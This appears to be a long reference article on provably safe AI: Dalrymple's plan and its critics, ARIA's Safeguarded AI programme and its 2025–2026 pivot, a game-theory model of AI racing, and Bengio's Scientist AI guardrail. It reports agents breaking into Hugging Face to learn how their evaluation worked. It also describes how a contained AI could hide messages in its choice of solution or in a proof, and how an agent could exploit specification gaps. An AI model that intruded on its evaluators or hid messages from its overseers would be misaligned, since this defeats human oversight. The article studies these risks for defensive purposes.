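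In Kolly and Segerie's version, each scale has its own laws, and the model simulates chemistry only when it matters, for example when a robot in the room is running an experiment that could explode. A policy that passed the check would also be too conservative to include risky physics experiments, so the model doesn't need a unified theory of physics to rule them out. Dalrymple expected the world model mostly to consolidate science that people already understood, and he expected the new ideas to come from the engineering that the AI would do inside it.

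This does not resolve the chemist's deeper worry, which is that a very capable AI might design a nanomachine that relies on some small effect the usual approximations miss. People would then need an equally capable AI to tell them what the design does. He did not think this made the whole plan unworkable. He suggested keeping the AI away from laboratories and letting it write recipes, which people would then test behind strict security. This seems sensible, but it puts slow human experiments back into the schedule, which makes D longer.

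Another commenter asked what a formal world model would have to contain for a much simpler goal, a screen that reliably shows which program a computer is running. An AI could tamper with the screen through an undiscovered software flaw, so it seemed that either the model would have to include every such flaw or someone would have to verify the entire computer. The reply was that a conservative model can reject any action that might exploit a flaw, without knowing whether the flaw exists. The commenter agreed that proofs about single actions looked easier, but he doubted that any competitive method was close. He also had no idea how to begin proving that a sentence won't persuade people in ways they would have objected to beforehand, which is a serious gap in a plan that lists a very persuasive chatbot among its options.

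A fourth critic, who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple in person, found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way. He thought a factory was about the least such an AI should be able to manage to be useful. He also doubted that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider, and that companies would accept the cost even if everything else worked. Dalrymple gives a partial answer in a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. He says robots could probably install solar panels under a formal specification, without harming animals or irreversibly changing existing structures, and while speaking to people only from a highly structured script.

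He grants in the same comment that such tasks may not end the acute risk period, and that the plan's most likely failure is that the AI does nothing. A coarse, conservative model is quicker to build because it treats whatever it leaves out as possibly dangerous, but the more it leaves out, the more actions it rules out. Installing solar panels might be allowed, but an act drastic enough to stop every unsafe AI project probably depends on the details of chemistry, software or human psychology that the builders left out to save time. The reply that a coarse model may suffice is therefore convincing for a useful machine but much less convincing for a stabilization AI. The model would have to be good enough for some protective act that is both strong and simple to specify, and none of the participants named such an act.

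Politics also adds delays. Somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are, how much weight each gets and how to count their gains and losses. One commenter saw this as a bigger problem than the mathematics. Kolly thought the formal models probably shouldn't be public, since someone could steal or leak them. He conceded that secrecy would make it harder to bring in researchers from many countries.

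Though some were discouraged, one supporter decided to put his own time and resources into the plan after more than twenty hours of conversation with Dalrymple. He gave it a 10 to 20% chance of becoming, within a couple of years, a credible alternative to scaling up language models.

### Segerie's verdict

Segerie later reviewed his own post in a comment underneath it, probably written around the start of 2025, some twenty months after the original post. The available copies of the comment are undated, but it mentions o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. It also reads like a contribution to the annual review in which LessWrong's users reassess older posts, and the results of the review for 2023 came out on 6 February 2025.

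Segerie was impressed by Dalrymple's coalition-building. Dalrymple had become a programme director at ARIA, with $74 million over four years, and had published his manifesto with AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. Segerie still considered Dalrymple's plan the only one that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period by itself, and in a somewhat democratic way, but wrote that "it's probably not going to happen in time."

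His scoring of the roadmap explains why. Of the stage 1 projects he listed, the mathematical framework had a large team of mathematicians working on it. Language models could more or less write PRISM already, thanks to general progress in AI. Nobody had produced the AI guidance for the model checker or the toy Super Mario. He considered stage 2 obsolete, because ARIA now funded the work, and stage 3 "almost here".

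The score for stage 3 is generous. The roadmap called for commitments from the leading AI companies, which are the ones that would have to halt, and a government grant with a manifesto does not commit any of them. Segerie himself wrote that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than he had thought, and that a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory, was not really an idea that politicians would consider.

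The missing prototypes worried Segerie most, and he gave them as his main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers. He argued that someone should already have made the toy game if it was simple, and that people needed to know if it wasn't. A reply to his review was more damaging. Its writer had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year and had no idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could be, and when he asked Kosoy, she couldn't guess either. The strawberry commenter had asked at the outset for a minimal example that showed the mathematics working, and Dalrymple had apparently agreed that one should be possible. ARIA did later invite proposals for prototypes in environments such as Atari games. Segerie's suggested fallback was to give up the formal proofs and have AI write safe systems as ordinary, readable software.

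Dalrymple, a former programme director at ARIA according to his online profile, has changed his mind about the problem the plan was meant to solve. In *Dialogue: Is There a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he tells Gabriel Alfour that AI systems are much easier to align than he had thought, because the most efficient way for them to become strategically capable is to learn and correct nearly all human concepts. Alfour answers that neither people nor language models have yet discovered what it means to be good. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov thinks that Dalrymple was convinced mostly by thousands of hours of conversation with the models, which is hard for anyone else to check. If Dalrymple is right, S could come much sooner, because nobody would have to simulate the world first. One reason to doubt him is that agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find out how their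 evaluation worked.

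## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 ARIA announced Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme, which it backed with £59 million. The programme gave him the chance to test a smaller version of his plan. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reports that ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with the safety standards for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in December 2027.

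Each application in the programme would get its own world model, covering only the parts of the world that the application affects, such as an electricity grid and the people who depend on it. The programme therefore did not need to simulate the whole world.

### How a gatekeeper works

Developers usually check an AI system by asking it test questions or by red-teaming, which means hiring skilled people to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple objected that a clean result is little evidence about cases nobody tried. A user might phrase a request in a new way, or build the model into a larger program that calls it thousands of times. He wanted a guarantee that holds from every starting condition in an infinite set of plausible ones, which testing cannot provide.

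*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, sets out the general framework. A guarantee of this kind needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The gatekeeper workflow is one way to produce all three with the help of frontier AI. For an electricity grid it would go like this:

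1. World model: engineers fine-tune copies of a frontier model to read scientific papers and data and to question experts. The copies propose additions to a mathematical description of the grid, and people review each one, much as software companies review code.
2. Specification: another copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and turns their conclusions into a formal limit on harm.
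3. Controller: the engineers train a neural network to run the grid. The training also rewards it for being easy to prove things about.
4. Proof certificate: an AI searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit from every starting condition.
5. Checker: a small program, which people have formally verified, checks the certificate. The operators deploy the controller only if the certificate passes.

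The AI in the first two steps would have roughly human ability, while the AI that searches for proofs could be far more capable.

Dalrymple's example of a specification is a limit on harm relative to doing nothing. In simplified notation:

P(someone comes to harm in W(AI, ω) but not in W(nothing, ω)) < 1/10,000

W is the world model, and ω stands for everything the builders cannot know in advance, such as tomorrow's weather or a failing transformer. For each ω, the model compares what happens if the AI controls the grid with what happens if the AI does nothing. Suppose a hospital loses power in a storm. The harm counts towards the limit if the hospital lost power because the AI had drained a battery the day before, but not if it would have lost power anyway.

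If the limit in that formula applies to a single day, the risk over a year can reach 3.65%. The formula measures only the probability that at least one person comes to harm, so one injury and a million deaths count the same. The limit also depends on how "nothing" is defined. If it means a grid that nobody balances, the comparison is with a national blackout, and the AI could do a great deal of damage without exceeding the limit.

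A proof cannot show whether they made these choices well. Dalrymple accepted this in an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*. He expected machines to check the proofs and people to check that the proofs were about the right thing.

A complex system can get into too many states for anyone to prove in advance that a powerful controller will act safely in all of them. Dalrymple therefore expected to add a much smaller backup controller, designed only to keep the system safe. Before each action, the gatekeeper calculates the probability that it will lead to a state from which the backup could not recover. If that probability is too high, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible. People prove in advance that this procedure works, meaning that if the system starts in a recoverable state and every check very probably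 keeps it in one, the system will very probably stay safe for the period the proof covers.

The AI that does the design work might be too dangerous to talk to, since it could be extremely persuasive or write malware that nobody could stop. Dalrymple wanted to run it on a system of formally verified hardware and software that limits what information gets in or out. Operators would give it only problems with exactly one best solution and require a proof that its solution is correct and unique, because if several solutions were equally good, the AI could send a hidden message through its choice among them. The proof could also hide a message, so the operators would check it inside that system and release only the solution.

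Dalrymple later relaxed the standard of proof because he was unsure that AI could find full proofs for such systems. A revision of his thesis also accepts estimates from randomised calculations, provided that an AI searches for the worst cases. These calculations are certain to approach the right answer only if they run for long enough, so an estimate can still be wrong when the calculation stops. Some of the "guarantees" would therefore have been closer to very thorough testing.

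### The demonstration due in 2027

The AI system in Dalrymple's closing demonstration had to be more effective and more robust than existing operations in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The fifteen-year goal, defence against rogue AI, also depended on other countries and companies agreeing to take the same approach.

Under ARIA's call for machine-learning proposals, the mathematicians had to finish defining the programme's formal language in September 2026. Software engineers would complete the tools in August or September 2027, and the application teams would deliver products or pilots by the end of that year. The application teams would have only three or four months with the finished tools, although they could presumably start with early versions. In the podcast, recorded before ARIA changed course, Dalrymple said he expected the demonstration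 around 2028. About 57 mathematicians were then working on the theory, and he described the whole design as mostly theoretical.

He thought there would be time because he expected a long "critical period" between AI becoming too dangerous to release and AI becoming too capable for anyone to contain. During that period, people could use contained AI to do valuable work and to prepare for rogue AI, for example by writing software without exploitable flaws or building monitors to detect new pathogens on aircraft.

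His median estimate for the length of this period was six or seven years, though he stressed how uncertain this was. He assumed that effective computing power, which combines better hardware with better algorithms, would grow about tenfold a year, and that the period would span six or seven tenfold increases. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the period shrinks to a little over three years.

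### The cancellation of November 2025

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single grant of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's money. The winner would do all the machine-learning work in 2026 and 2027 inside a secure British non-profit, and would have to bring at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA ruled out for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts. It required strict security because a general method for making AI meet a specification would also work for harmful specifications.

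Applicants had to predict how much their results would improve over the two years, taking into account the progress that general AI would make anyway. Accounting for that progress turned out to be decisive. The call closed on 1 October. Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped the selection in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November.

Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements were consistent with this. He now thought that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the skills the £18 million was meant to buy. He had told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop right away, and the chief executive agreed.

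Weak bids could also explain why Dalrymple expected to choose nobody. His thesis had listed as an open question whether the programme could attract strong enough machine-learning teams in Britain, and few groups can set up a secure non-profit institution and start research within months. He did not mention the quality of the bids in the interview, so the decision is only moderate evidence that frontier AI had made the work unnecessary.

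Dalrymple's new leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall would secure such a connection. He now expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner too, and software gives faster feedback than physical infrastructure. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had already shown with its HACMS programme that verified software can be meaningfully secure.

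He also planned to release the tools openly, so that AI companies could train models on them. Proofs make a better training signal than software tests because a proof has to hold in every case, while a model can sometimes pass tests by cheating. Dalrymple called this a win-win, since models that are better at proofs make the tools more useful. The same training may also make frontier models more generally capable, which would bring F, the date of the first dangerous system, a little closer.

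### The second thesis

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned call for applications in physical infrastructure. According to its programme page, this was because ARIA now considered a hypothesis behind the original strategy falsified. The programme had hoped to offer the world a safer way to use powerful AI than a general chatbot, on the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. A company that uses a gatekeeper makes its own AI safer, but it doesn't make a dangerous model that somebody else has already downloaded any safer.

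Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director that spring, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In May she published a second thesis, in which she explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme therefore moved the £18 million into its tools and turned to societal resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

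The new tools are meant for large groups of AI agents working on proofs in parallel. The agents would share a database that can reject any new claim without a valid proof, so they could build on one another's results without trusting one another. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions, where most of the remaining mistakes would be.

Much of the gatekeeper remains in this version. Ammann's examples still include a limit on harm relative to doing nothing, as well as a controller with a monitor and a backup. She no longer tries to make this the only way anyone deploys powerful AI.

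Ammann's open question about whether models will stay steerable through 2030 matters even with a trusted checker. The checker would reject a false proof from a hostile agent, but it would not detect a gap the agent could exploit in a specification it had helped to write. Human reviewers would have to find that gap, in a process that might move much faster than they are used to.

### Awards and results up to December 2026

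The first big test of the new direction is a £20 million cybersecurity programme. In May 2026, ARIA's call for the programme offered three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 to £3.5 million each to build security-critical software and use AI to help prove its main properties. Every eight weeks, an independent red team spends a week attacking each system. The attacks are necessary even when the proofs are correct, because a specification can leave out a real route of attack, and the unverified hardware or software that the proof relies on can have flaws.

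One suggested target, close to Dalrymple's firewall, is the software that decides which devices may connect to a private network. Many organisations run such networks on WireGuard, a widely used method for making encrypted connections between computers. A blue team could write this software for a WireGuard network, then prove that only authorised devices can find and reach the others. The proof would have to hold when a device joins, changes its key or loses its permission. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the organisation's identity records are correct, so a criminal who tricks staff into registering a false identity would still get in.

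ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July and have them work from 1 September to November 2027, which is time for at most eight cycles. On 18 November 2026, ARIA had not yet named the winners but intended to "in the coming months". Some of them may already have started work. ARIA is also accepting new applications, which it reviews every quarter. A team that joins in March 2027 would have time for four full cycles.

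Results from the older parts of the programme are mostly preparatory and do not include a working gatekeeper. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, seven closed and fifteen active. The closed projects included that of Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian mathematics was very important to the Open Agency Architecture. One application team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools.

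Dalrymple had become pessimistic about the schedule before he gave up the directorship. In a January interview with the Guardian, reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he said that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thought there might still be time for the next best thing, which was to control and limit the damage.

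Yet in the same month, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. He had come to think both that the proofs would be late and that people would need them less.

His views on alignment have since changed further. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* covers the new approach he announced in April 2026, based on coalitions of aligned AI systems, and gives his estimate as 5%. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* describes his view that some existing systems are, more likely than not, already aligned enough to improve themselves in a good direction. Transformer disagrees and considers some of the biggest alignment problems far from solved. A gatekeeper was meant to avoid relying on anyone's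 judgment of a model's character.

### Overtaken, or ahead of schedule?

There is a good case that frontier AI overtook the programme. ARIA started the programme in 2024 with the idea of building a contained, provably safe alternative while the most dangerous AI stayed closed. Within two years ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning work and the planned call for physical applications, and no longer expected an international agreement in time. Even if everything had gone to plan, the demonstration would have come at the end of 2027, when several forecasters expect AI to be taking over AI research.

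Ammann is betting that faster AI progress will also make ARIA's tools useful sooner. If general models can write formal descriptions and search for proofs, ARIA doesn't need to spend two years training specialized ones, and its tools improve with each new model. The new timetable gives this some support, since a blue team that started on 1 September 2026 could have had its first verified component by late October, fourteen months before the original products were due.

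But verified software is much easier to produce than a provably safe AI controller. The £18 million grant covered four jobs: building world models, reasoning consistently about them, checking that plans are safe, and training controllers with a guarantee and a backup. Frontier models are improving fastest at programming and mathematics, which should help with the first three. It is less clear why ordinary progress would produce controllers with guarantees, since companies can sell AI systems without them. Dalrymple claimed only that "many" of the necessary skills would arrive by default.

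So the optimistic reading is fairly convincing for software, and the pessimistic one is more convincing for the gatekeeper. A blue team's proof about a firewall is valuable, but it doesn't limit what an autonomous AI does elsewhere.

### Resilience without an end date

Resilience was part of the plan from the beginning, as Dalrymple's route to ending the acute risk period. Ammann's thesis still includes the defences, but without a promise that together they will ever be enough to end that period.

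The difference matters because risk accumulates. As an invented example, suppose unsafe AI has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year. The total risk over twenty years is then about 33%. Defences that halve the yearly risk reduce the total to about 18%, but the danger continues for as long as the unsafe systems do. A stabilization AI that removed the danger after three years would limit the total to about 6%.

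Software proofs can also cover only some routes to disaster. ARIA's call focuses on "pure cyber" attacks, which work entirely by sending data to a machine. ARIA attributes 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks to this category, which excludes phishing, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers. Even perfect proofs would not prevent most current losses from cyberattacks, and they would not address biological threats.

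However, resilience has no single deadline. The blue teams are due to finish seven months after April 2027, the latest of the hacking dates given earlier, but their software would still protect every organisation that installed it. Installation would also take time, because operators of critical infrastructure often run old code and cannot easily switch their systems off. ARIA therefore prefers components that fit into existing systems, and it judges teams partly on whether they have a realistic plan for getting their work into use.

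## How long rivals would wait for a safe system

A developer that uses only guaranteed-safe systems earns less than one that doesn't, and a rival may win the race while it holds back. In Appendix B of ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple used a simple game to find when two rivals would accept both disadvantages out of self-interest. The game gives a rough idea of how large P, the delay from pauses or agreements, could get without enforcement.

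Dalrymple hoped his programme would produce a scientific consensus on four points:

- Developers can get useful results from frontier AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.
- Such systems could eventually protect humanity well enough against rogue AI.
- This would take less than 15 years.
- In the meantime, the systems would earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could.

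He argued that this consensus would make mutual waiting a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

### The game

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose between safe design and mainstream AI. Payoffs run from 0, for an accident that ruins both players, to 1, for winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well.

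| Input | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|
| T, years until safe systems end the acute risk period | 10 |
| α₀, share of mainstream value earned during those years | 16.9% |
| Discount rate, the US federal funds rate at the time | 5.33% a year |
| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | 50% |
| Chance of an accident with safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance that a safe developer beats a mainstream one | 5% |
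| Value the loser keeps if a mainstream developer wins | 10% |

Dalrymple expected the builders of a safe system to share its benefits, so if a safe developer wins, the loser gets at least 99% as much as the winner.

A safe winner gives up most of its income for T years and earns the full amount afterwards. The share of mainstream value it retains overall, α, is

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T, where γ = 1/1.0533

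γ is the value today of a pound that arrives in a year. When T is 10, γ^T is 0.595, so the first ten years hold 40.5% of all future value and the later years hold 59.5%. The safe developer gets 16.9% of the first part and all of the second. That makes 0.068 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

The four combinations of choices give a player these average payoffs:

| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
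|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both choose safe design, each gets almost the whole 0.66. A player who races against a safe rival wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, so they contribute 0.475 to its average payoff. The few times the safe rival wins add about 0.03. If both race, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.10, and the 50% accident risk halves the average to 0.28. A player who chooses safe design while its rival races gets 0.08, mostly from the times the rival wins without an accident.

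Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a rabbit catches nothing. Here a player who expects its rival to wait does better by waiting (0.66 versus 0.51), and one who expects its rival to race does better by racing (0.28 versus 0.08). It is therefore stable for both players to wait or for both to race, but both end up much worse off if they race.

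*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. It rejects that case, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the term "trust dilemma" for a game with the same structure as the stag hunt, where the difficulty is giving both sides enough confidence that the other will cooperate. In Dalrymple's worked case, a player has to be about 57% sure that its rival will wait. That figure and the other recalculations below are this reference's own arithmetic from his formulas.

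A chart in the thesis shows that Dalrymple thought people in 2024 expected safe systems to take 30 years and earn 3% of mainstream value in the meantime. On those figures, both players would rather race together than wait together. He hoped a successful programme would change the expectation to 13 years and 6%, just enough to make the game a stag hunt, in which both would rather wait together. The plan depended on changing people's beliefs as well as building the technology. ARIA has since judged that a timely international consensus is less likely.

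### Fourteen years or two

Let q be the chance of an accident with mainstream AI. Waiting is stable if a player gets at least as much from waiting as from racing against a rival who waits:

0.989α ≥ 0.95(1 − q) + 0.049α

This simplifies to α ≥ 1.011(1 − q). In words, the share of value that a safe developer retains must be slightly larger than the chance that mainstream AI turns out well. The longest stable wait, again in this reference's own arithmetic, is:

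| Accident risk with mainstream AI | 5% of value kept meanwhile | 16.9% kept meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.2 years | 17.4 years |
| 25% | 5.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 15% | 3.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |

The 15-year condition is a little generous, because a 50% accident risk would not quite persuade players to wait that long unless the safe systems earned nearly 9% of mainstream value. The 5% condition hardly matters. Players who earned nothing while they waited would still wait 13.1 years at a 50% risk, so earning 5% adds only one more year. This helps the argument, because Ammann now puts the benefits in fields such as grid balancing and clinical trials at hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which is probably a tiny share of what unrestricted AI could earn.

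The length of the wait depends almost entirely on the assumed accident risk. Dalrymple chose 50% as the "minimally confident" value, which commits least to either an accident or a good outcome, and not as a forecast. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use 15% in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on a moratorium between two states. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that the risk of catastrophes such as a permanent loss of control is higher. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI takeover or a similar disaster. If players believe the risk is 10%, they wait about two years.

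Dalrymple's own estimate of the risk of extinction has fallen to about 5%. With 5% as the accident risk, his model supports a wait of about eleven months. The comparison is rough because an "accident" might include disasters short of extinction, but the risk would have to be much higher to support a ten-year wait.

For the ten-year case, the accident risk has to be at least 34%. In the earlier example, where the danger ended in late 2037, T is about eleven years from December 2026 and the risk has to be at least 37%. These thresholds also depend on the discount rate. Investors in an AI company probably want a much higher return than the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. At a discount rate of 10% a year, even a 50% accident risk justifies waiting only 9.5 years in the worked case, and a 20% discount rate reduces that to five years. A government that discounts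 the future at 1% a year would wait ten years even if the accident risk were only 9%.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The game may underestimate how long people would wait, because of how it values the waiting years. Its scale puts an accident at 0 and unrestricted AI at 1, so a year in which safe systems earn 16.9% of mainstream value counts as 83% of the way from unrestricted AI to an accident. That is reasonable for a firm that cares only about its AI profits, but odd for a government, whose citizens would be alive and living much as before.

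*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* starts from the opposite assumption, that nothing bad happens if neither side builds superintelligence. Waiting then costs nothing, and it is stable once the chance of doom exceeds

W / (W + X)

where W is the gain from winning and X is the loss from doom, both compared with not building. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post replies to a critic who claimed that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. That would be true only if doom were no worse than victory is good.

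But assuming that waiting does no harm is too optimistic as well, because delay postpones medical advances and leaves some people to die of diseases that AI might have cured. One commenter pointed out that a decision-maker might personally hope to live much longer thanks to superintelligence. A middle position is to count a year of waiting as half as good as a year with unrestricted AI. Setting α₀ to 50% in Dalrymple's formula gives a wait of 12.7 years at a 25% accident risk and 3.8 years at 10%. So a cautious government could accept the longer waits in the table, but at a 10% risk it would still wait less than a decade.

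*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether players wait or deploy. The harm falls on every player whichever option one of them chooses, so it cancels out of the comparison. It cancels only if one player's choice leaves the risk unchanged. That is nearly true in Dalrymple's game when the rival is racing anyway, because the careful player has only a 5% chance of finishing first. When the rival is waiting, choosing to race raises the risk from 0.6% to almost 50%, so the harm doesn't cancel. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what each player expects the other to do.

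### Rivals who disagree

Dalrymple's players are equally strong and believe the same risk figures. If they disagree about the risk, one confident player can be enough to start a race. Suppose one believes the accident risk is 10% and the other believes it is 50%. The optimist expects 0.89 from racing against a waiting rival and only 0.66 from waiting, so it races. Its rival can predict this and then expects 0.28 from racing and 0.08 from waiting, so it races too, even though it thinks the race has an even chance of killing everyone. It would prefer to wait while the optimist raced only if it believed the risk was above about 93%.

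Disagreement on this scale is realistic. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. So roughly half the field puts the risk below the lowest figure in the table.

Unequal strength causes a different problem. Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state leads, and they vary the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In some cases the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause is its one chance to overtake. They call this situation "Subversion", and it can't arise in a symmetric game. Equal strength doesn't remove the temptation to race, which is strongest in their model when the two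 states are evenly matched.

They also find that a smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. Dalrymple's game gives a similar result. The 10% of the value that a loser keeps does not affect whether a player wants to defect against a waiting rival, but it does affect how sure a player must be that its rival will wait. That threshold is 57%, and it would fall to 41% if the loser kept half the value. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore help, even from a developer that had no intention of slowing down.

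### Secret work and third parties

The players in Dalrymple's game choose once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this in a model of two profit-maximising firms. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

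Their results support the basic structure of Dalrymple's game. Of the two patterns, only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and pacing are stable at middling risk, as in the stag hunt, and only pacing is stable at high risk. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier, but racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI. The results also show a danger that Dalrymple leaves out. If AI is already ahead of safety when the firms stop, the risk continues during the pause until safety catches up.

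Secrecy makes pacing harder in their model because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Dalrymple's worked case, a secret defector gains nothing, because racing against an unsuspecting rival is worth only 0.51. But a player who cannot see its rival may not be 57% sure that the rival is waiting, which is the confidence it needs to wait too. The required confidence rises with the length of the wait, to 71% for 13 years and 83% for 15.

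ARIA meant for several actors to use the same open software to check certificates from one another's AI systems and confirm that those systems complied with international rules. Such a certificate can show that a particular system meets its specification, but inspectors would still have to find out what a rival's computers were doing, because the rival could have a second system elsewhere.

Trust is harder to reach with more players. Suppose each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting, and a single rival that races spoils the outcome as much as the one rival does by racing in the two-player game. The chance that all of them wait is then 59% with five rivals, which is just enough for the worked case, and 53% with six, which is too low.

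### A safe system that might not arrive

The game also assumes that the safe design will work and that everyone knows when it will be ready. Some uncertainty about the date is harmless. A player who thinks T is equally likely to be 5 or 15 years should be slightly more willing to wait than one who is sure it is 10, because early gains count for more. Learning that the system will take longer than expected is more serious. If T turned out to be 18 years instead of 10, waiting would stop being stable even at a 50% accident risk. But if the schedule slips by a year every year, the remaining wait always looks like ten years, so the players keep waiting for a system that never arrives.

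Suppose both players in the worked case wait ten years, discover that the design doesn't work and then race. Each gets a total payoff of about 0.23 from the wait and the late race, slightly less than from racing at the start. With this risk included, waiting is stable only if the design has more than about a 60% chance of working. The critic in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* who found even a provably safe robot factory implausible would presumably put the chance far lower.

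A commenter on the post that introduced the thesis, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, doubted that developers would accept what he called a "95% safety tax". He thought that if safe systems earned only 5% of what unconstrained AI could, somebody would have to enforce the restrictions worldwide to stop bad actors from relaxing them.

The 5% applies only until the acute risk period ends, after which Dalrymple's formula counts the full value. Giving up 95% for 14 years reduces the discounted total by 49%, and the reduction in the worked case is 34%. This is still a very large sacrifice, but a player might rationally make it to avoid a 50% chance of losing everything.

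This answer works better for governments than for companies, because a company has to pay staff and investors during the lean years and can collect the later gains only if it survives. The answer also doesn't cover a third developer who thinks the risk is 5%, for whom racing is the better choice however small the others' sacrifice is. Either enforcement would have to reach that developer, or the two who agreed to wait would have to stay far enough ahead that the third could not catch up before T.

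## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals of its own

In Dalrymple's game, rivals who put the accident risk at 10% wait only about two years, so a rough safeguard available soon could be worth more than a later proof. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a safeguard, called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped write the framework behind ARIA's gatekeeper, founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it.

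### A machine that only answers questions

According to the paper, an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI has intelligence, but its only output is a probability, and its designers try to train it so that it doesn't develop goals.

In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that today's models pick up goals in two ways. They first learn to imitate text written by people who had goals. Developers then reward them for results, including pleasing human raters.

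The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes explanations for the data and gives each a weight. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the explanations. Experts would have had to check Dalrymple's world model line by line. Bengio's world model is a neural network that writes its explanations as statements in ordinary or formal language, and users can ask for a more detailed justification of any of them.

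The training data need unusual preparation, which is meant to teach the model to explain what people say rather than imitate them. If somebody has written that AI will never surpass humans, the system records as fact only that this person wrote it. The truth of the claim is a separate, hidden variable, and it is one possible cause of the sentence alongside others such as the writer's motives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reserves the status of observed fact for things like measurements, proofs and the output of computer programs.

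Training must also ignore the effects of the predictions. If developers kept whichever version proved most accurate after release, they might select one whose predictions make the world more predictable, so they train on a fixed dataset instead. If a published forecast swings an election, the result can enter only a later training run, as ordinary data. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a long-running plan to develop.

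Some forecasts come true because someone published them. If predicting a bank run would cause the run and predicting calm would prevent it, either prediction would be accurate, and whoever chooses between them decides what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit.

### Blocking an action

Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail that checks what another AI is about to do and can stop it. For example, if an AI agent looking after a hospital's computers tried to install a software package, Scientist AI would check the installation before it went ahead and could block it.

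1. The agent submits the action, and the guardrail holds it back.
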